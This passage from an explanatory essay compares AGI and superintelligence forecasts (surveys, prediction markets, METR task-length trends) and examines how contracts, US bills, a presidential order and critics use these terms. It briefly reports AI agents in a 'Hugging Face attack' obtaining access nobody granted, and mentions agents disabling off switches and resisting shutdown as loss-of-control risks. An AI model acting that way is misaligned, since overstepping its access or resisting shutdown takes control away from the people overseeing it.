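The poll is too small to show what researchers in general believe, but it shows that some researchers use the three terms for different things. Of the respondents, 52.4 per cent said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, yet 46.6 per cent said it exists already or will within two years. Some respondents may expect the breakthrough very soon.

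In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the question that comes closest to asking about the singularity uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24 per cent chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11 per cent chance of being at level 10.

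Together, these add up to a 35 per cent chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but the same panel's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The exact difference means little because the comparison mixes averages with medians. Still, it suggests that many of the experts think AI could transform society without meeting a strict definition of AGI, which is evidence against treating AGI and the transformation as the same event.

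In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. This is relevant to the case for strict rules on AGI, but the question was about AI progress in general, so the answers can't show whether researchers attribute the risk to generality, superintelligence or something else.

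### From a chance of AGI to a chance of a rapid takeoff

The chance that AGI arrives by some date and then leads quickly to superintelligence is

P(AGI by the date) × P(superintelligence soon after, given AGI)

For Müller and Bostrom's survey, the first number is 50 per cent by 2040, and the second is 10 per cent if "soon" means two years:

0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05

The same respondents who thought AGI by 2040 was as likely as not therefore gave only about a 5 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by then and that superintelligence would follow within two years. The chance is 37.5 per cent (0.50 × 0.75) if the limit is thirty years instead of two, but superintelligence could then come as late as 2070. Reporting this survey as a "50 per cent chance of the singularity by 2040" would overstate the chance tenfold if "singularity" means a rapid takeoff.

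Replacing the first number in the calculation with one from a newer survey produces a figure that isn't really anybody's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying that by Müller and Bostrom's 10 per cent gives 4 per cent.

Müller and Bostrom's survey asked about a machine as good as a typical person, while the newer panel's AGI outperforms nine professionals out of ten. That AGI is closer to superintelligence, so the 10 per cent estimate may be too low for it. The earlier survey's respondents had also never seen a large language model write code, and might answer quite differently now.

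A less obvious problem is that people who expect AGI soon may also be the ones who expect a rapid takeoff. Suppose a panel has two members:

| | AGI by the date | Rapid takeoff, given AGI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Ben | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Average | 50% | 26% | 22.6% |

If we multiply the two averages, we get 13 per cent, but the average of Ana's and Ben's own probabilities that both events will happen is 22.6 per cent. We can calculate the second figure only if we know which answers came from the same person, and with two separate panels nobody answered both questions. The calculation for Müller and Bostrom's survey has the same weakness, because it multiplies medians. Researchers could avoid this by asking each respondent for the probability that both events will happen.

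METR (2025) tried something close to this with the Forecasting Research Institute. They gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical results from tests of AI research ability, and asked how much progress would speed up if each occurred. The study was a small pilot, but it links the two steps within each person's answers and ties the forecast to a result that somebody could later observe.

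### How forecasters arrive at their dates

Surveys capture the opinions of people who know the technology, and repeating them shows how those opinions change. But Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing about AI is different from being good at forecasting, and that nobody can have a record of predicting AGI correctly. The results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses to its latest survey, and about 10 per cent replied. The survey's organisers think employees of the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. Those employees have seen the newest models, but they also have the most to gain from exciting forecasts.

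Forecasting platforms respond to news much faster. On Metaculus, the median estimate for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A platform has to settle each question, so it needs a test that anyone can check, such as whether an AI can assemble a model car. These tests are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI, so the forecast dates tend to be earlier. On platforms that use real money, few people want to tie up their money until a date as distant as 2045. With so few bets, a rich participant could move the price.

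A third method is to extend a trend. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete half the time. At the end of 2025 the best figure was about five hours. Reaching a 40-hour working week takes three doublings:

5 → 10 → 20 → 40

At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, this takes 21 months, until about autumn 2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the more recent pace at roughly four months, in which case it takes a year. The calculation uses real measurements, but it assumes that the trend continues. It also leaves out reliability. A 50 per cent success rate on week-long assignments would be too low for an employee, and METR's tests of Claude Mythos Preview gave a task length of at least 16 hours at that rate but only about three hours at 80 per cent.

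METR also said in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the trend might reach 40 hours on schedule without anyone being able to confirm it.

Other forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI will need, often by comparison with the brain, and when developers will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of about 2050, and later data moved it to around 2030. Such models have the advantage of making their assumptions explicit, but estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and a modest change to them can shift the result by decades.

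Sarma and colleagues consider all specific dates unreliable, but they are more confident in the direction of change because surveys, platforms and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates, but that no group's forecasts looked especially reliable. The forecasts could neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

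The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since the forecasters aren't independent. They use the same chatbots, read each other's essays and watch the same benchmarks. If language models don't lead to AGI, most of these forecasts will be wrong. Forecasts can also influence what happens, as Sarma and colleagues note. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon attracts investment, which may bring AGI forward, but the forecast could also lead governments to restrict development and delay it.

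### How earlier forecasts have fared

Many early predictions were far too optimistic. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge gave a wider range in 1993, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not yet ended. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) begins with the most precise forecast, von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026, which also failed.

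*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll in which Donald Michie questioned people at a lecture series in London. Most of them thought human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away, and it had not been achieved by 2022.

Sarma and colleagues report two findings from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level. Experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed, and people tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were speaking. The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit this pattern. The predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024 instead of staying constant, but the 2024 figure is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala learned to distrust.

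Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake on questions with a clear answer. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about many future events. One was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters a 2.3 per cent chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One unlikely event proves little, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen.

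But the same thing happened in 2026. In the April–May survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, close to the year-end forecast with more than seven months to go.

People who follow AI closely have made better short-term forecasts. AI Futures Project found that the volunteers in its 2025 exercise were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. The same volunteers' middle date for machines that beat humans at every cognitive task was 2030, so it is natural to trust that date more.

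Their success at forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence that human-level AI will arrive by 2030. When Epoch AI split similar forecasters by their expected date, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, moved his own date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and a year later his group again forecast the intelligence explosion for 2027.

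Two people can therefore agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of around 2031 at the time of one such comparison, while Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize has argued that AGI is several decades away. A benchmark result that both expected can't show which of them is right.

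## How laws, contracts and public debate use the two ideas

Laws and contracts need conditions that someone can check, but forecasters can disagree for years about whether AGI has arrived. Most legal texts that mention AGI or superintelligence rely on something simpler, such as a date or the amount of computing power used in training. People arguing in public can be less exact, and they often treat the danger of AGI and the prospect of a singularity as one subject.

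### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would have no commercial rights to anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI, so a lot of money depended on a term that OpenAI's Charter defined only loosely. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed.

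| Version | When AGI counts as achieved | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not specified beyond the Charter | Microsoft's commercial rights end |
| 2023 agreement, as The Information reported it | When OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors could receive | As before |
| October 2025 | When OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel agrees | Microsoft loses its share of revenue and its rights to OpenAI's research methods |
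| April 2026 | The announcement doesn't mention AGI | Nothing: payments run through 2030 and the licence through 2032 |

The profit test required a forecast, because the condition was the *ability* to generate profit, which accountants can't count the way they count profit itself. The two companies also had opposite interests in that forecast, since one had reason to make it high and the other low. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. The iPhone has been very profitable without being intelligent, and the $400-an-hour system in the earlier thought experiment might never earn much even though it would be an AGI.

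The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. But a panel still needs a definition of AGI, and OpenAI (2025) didn't give one when it announced the arrangement. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed.

Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that it was removed. Under the 2025 version, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's revenue share would have depended on the panel's decision. But when Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI, his remarks apparently had no financial effect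 on either company.

### Two bills and a petition

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

1. It can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
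2. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can "potentially exhibit" the capacity to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control", posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second characteristic is roughly AGI. The third adds self-modification and danger, so a human-level system that can rewrite itself could qualify as a superintelligence without far surpassing people at anything. Because danger is part of the definition, whether a superintelligence would be dangerous can't be an open question in the bill's own terms. An evaluator would also find it very hard to show that a system lacked the third characteristic, because almost any capable program could "potentially" do something that "could plausibly" get around its supervisors.

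The developers' duties apply to anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the system meets this definition. They would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence appears only as a subject for the programme to study, with options for Congress that include nationalization if superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

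The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" could cause more trouble in practice. It includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would count. The programme is supposed to collect data on how likely such incidents are, and if it applied the definition literally, it would group the long answer with an agent that disables its own off switch.

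A vague definition matters much more in a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* instead describes the first criterion as AI that *surpasses* people across *most* fields.

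The choice between "match" and "surpass" could decide whether a company is already breaking the law. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is close to common definitions of AGI, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig thought AGI already existed in 2023. The summary doesn't specify which people a system has to match or how many tasks make a broad range. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so prosecutors would need clearer answers to these questions than AI researchers have given so far.

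The bill also includes a separate pause on advanced AI, with a condition that developers can check in advance. The Standard says the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure the EU uses to presume systemic risk. It would last until a new federal department had enough staff and had set safety rules. Neither the House nor the Senate version had left committee when The Standard described them.

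The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is less detailed and sets a higher capability threshold. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so its proposed prohibition would not cover AGI that only matches humans. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Polls could measure both, but the statement doesn't set a percentage for either or name anyone to judge the result. Legislators would have to supply these details, although a petition can omit them.

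### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full order, which gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition is easy to apply because it excludes almost nothing, and even an ordinary spam filter now counts as a Super Intelligence in official correspondence.

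According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Trump objected that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful." Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the change an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Sanders wants to ban "superintelligence," while the executive branch uses nearly the same word for the whole industry. A voter who hears that Congress may outlaw superintelligence could reasonably wonder whether the ban would cover ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

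The order changes no statute and imposes no duties on private companies, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out. But it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the technology's new capabilities. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, existing AI laws could cover different products.

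Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, will make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech. Under such a rule, a retailer might have to tell investors that it uses super intelligence to plan deliveries, and investors would find it harder to spot a company actually claiming to have built something superhuman.

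The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on the day of the order, has the term in its title but doesn't use it as a trigger. The accord asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they break into other systems
- a team that checks those controls
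- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

Outsiders can easily tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The accord is voluntary, though Arnold & Porter warns that a signatory that breaks its public promise could face a claim for deceptive practices.

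The United States and China don't even use the same name for their AI talks. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Reuters reported that Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless for a series of meetings, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty restricting superintelligence, because one side could think it had agreed to limit a future system while the other thought it had agreed to limit the AI industry.

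### AI as a normal technology

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a useful milestone has to be recognizable and have consequences when someone reaches it. The first nuclear explosion was unmistakable and changed military strategy almost at once. They think a declaration of AGI would not help companies plan or governments decide which safety measures to adopt.

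Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains why they don't expect sudden effects. An invention changes society only after people turn it into products, adopt them and reorganize their work. Electric motors, for example, took about 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. The essay counts electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial.

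Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it. They would rather restrict permissions, monitor systems and make society better at absorbing damage than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they argue creates a single point of failure.

The AGI clause supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position on definitions. Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried to make AGI a contractual milestone, then replaced it with calendar dates. The Hugging Face attack fits their account less well, because OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had decided to give them. But the obvious remedy was still to isolate the agents properly and watch them more closely, which is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They could endorse most of the White House accord, though not its title.

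### AGI as a cover for other interests

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are more suspicious of the people who use the term. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They argue that officials can use the promise of a technology that will soon provide endless abundance as an excuse to neglect present problems, and companies can use it to ask for public money and light regulation. For instance, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think the promise of AGI helped motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 but the Senate later rejected.

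They say that "AGI" is supposed to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. Fifteen months later, the White House switched to the term "Super Intelligence" for much the same reason. Hindustan Times reports that Trump wanted to improve the technology's public image, when 71 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll preferred stricter rules.

Someone with a stake in a claim can still be right. A drug company profits when people believe in its vaccine, but researchers still have to find out whether the vaccine works. Hanna and Bender's explanation of the term as a cover also fits some speakers much better than others, because people with opposite aims use it. Sanders and Casar talk about superintelligence to take power away from AI companies, and Hawley and Blumenthal would make those companies open their models to inspectors.

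### Why some people don't want to wait

Supporters of limits on superintelligence reply that by the time everyone agrees it exists, it may be too late to control it. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* quotes Sanders comparing AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who need to brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

This reply depends on how fast AI improves. The AI Act's high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. In Forethought's example of a software feedback loop that starts fast, AI software becomes about 32 times as efficient in ten months. Legislators who waited for proof of such a loop could not finish a law in time. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, legislators would have many chances to act, and a ban imposed too early would deprive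 people of useful technology.

Slow adoption doesn't entirely remove the worry, because the feedback loop could run inside an AI company without waiting for customers. A sensible response to this uncertainty is to measure how fast AI software is improving. Regulators could require the software measurements that Eth and Davidson recommend and draft stricter rules that would take effect only if progress passed a set speed. This costs much less than a ban, but it works only if the companies measure honestly and the government can act within weeks.

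### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the superintelligence debate often say that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three preregistered online survey experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

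Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed amount of worry. But the participants read only a handful of headlines and answered straight away, so the study doesn't show what years of such headlines would do. It also doesn't test Hanna and Bender's version, which concerns officials and money. If a committee has 50 hours for hearings and spends 20 on superintelligence, it has only 30 left for biased recruitment software, even if its members worry about both. To find out whether such distraction happens, someone would have to compare legislators' calendars and research budgets.

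### The case for rules without a singularity

Some of the reasons for regulating general AI systems would still hold even if an intelligence explosion were impossible and AI improved at a steady pace.

| Reason for strict rules | If there will be no singularity |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Unchanged. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is dangerous even if nobody ever improves it. |
| Scale | Unchanged. One flaw can still mislead every hospital whose software runs on the same model. |
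| Loss of control | Mostly unchanged for agents like today's, but a system is less likely to become unstoppable before anyone notices. |
| Irreversibility within months | Much weaker. Rules and defences have time to catch up. |
| No second attempt | Much weaker. People can usually learn from a failure and try again. |

The evidence for the first three reasons, including the virology tests and the Hugging Face attack, comes from systems that had not set off an intelligence explosion. The last two reasons depend heavily on speed. Suppose a government takes 18 months to notice a new kind of failure, investigate it and change the rules. If AI ability doubles every year, it grows about 2.8-fold in that time, and the investigators' findings are probably still useful. If it doubles every month, it grows more than 260,000-fold, and the new rules apply to systems that nobody uses any more. Learning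 from accidents, which has made aviation so safe, depends on something like the slower pace.

Some harms would be irreversible even if progress were steady, such as the release of a dangerous downloadable model or an engineered pandemic. Governments and companies might also gradually hand over decisions until they no longer had staff who could take them back. These risks are good reasons to act before release in particular cases, but much weaker reasons to permanently ban every system above a general level of ability.

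The same assumption affects the three American texts differently. It would affect only the title of the White House accord. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would still be useful, although there might be little for it to study about superintelligence. Sanders and Casar could still argue for a new department and for removing dangerous capabilities such as resistance to shutdown, but their permanent ban would be much harder to defend.

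People who merge the two claims miss these differences. A critic who shows that AI isn't yet speeding up its own development may think this defeats the case for testing whether models can help with cyberattacks, but that case never depended on AI speeding up its own development. Supporters of regulation make the opposite mistake when they treat each break-in by an AI agent as a sign that the singularity has begun. If no singularity follows, the public may conclude that the break-ins were hype too.
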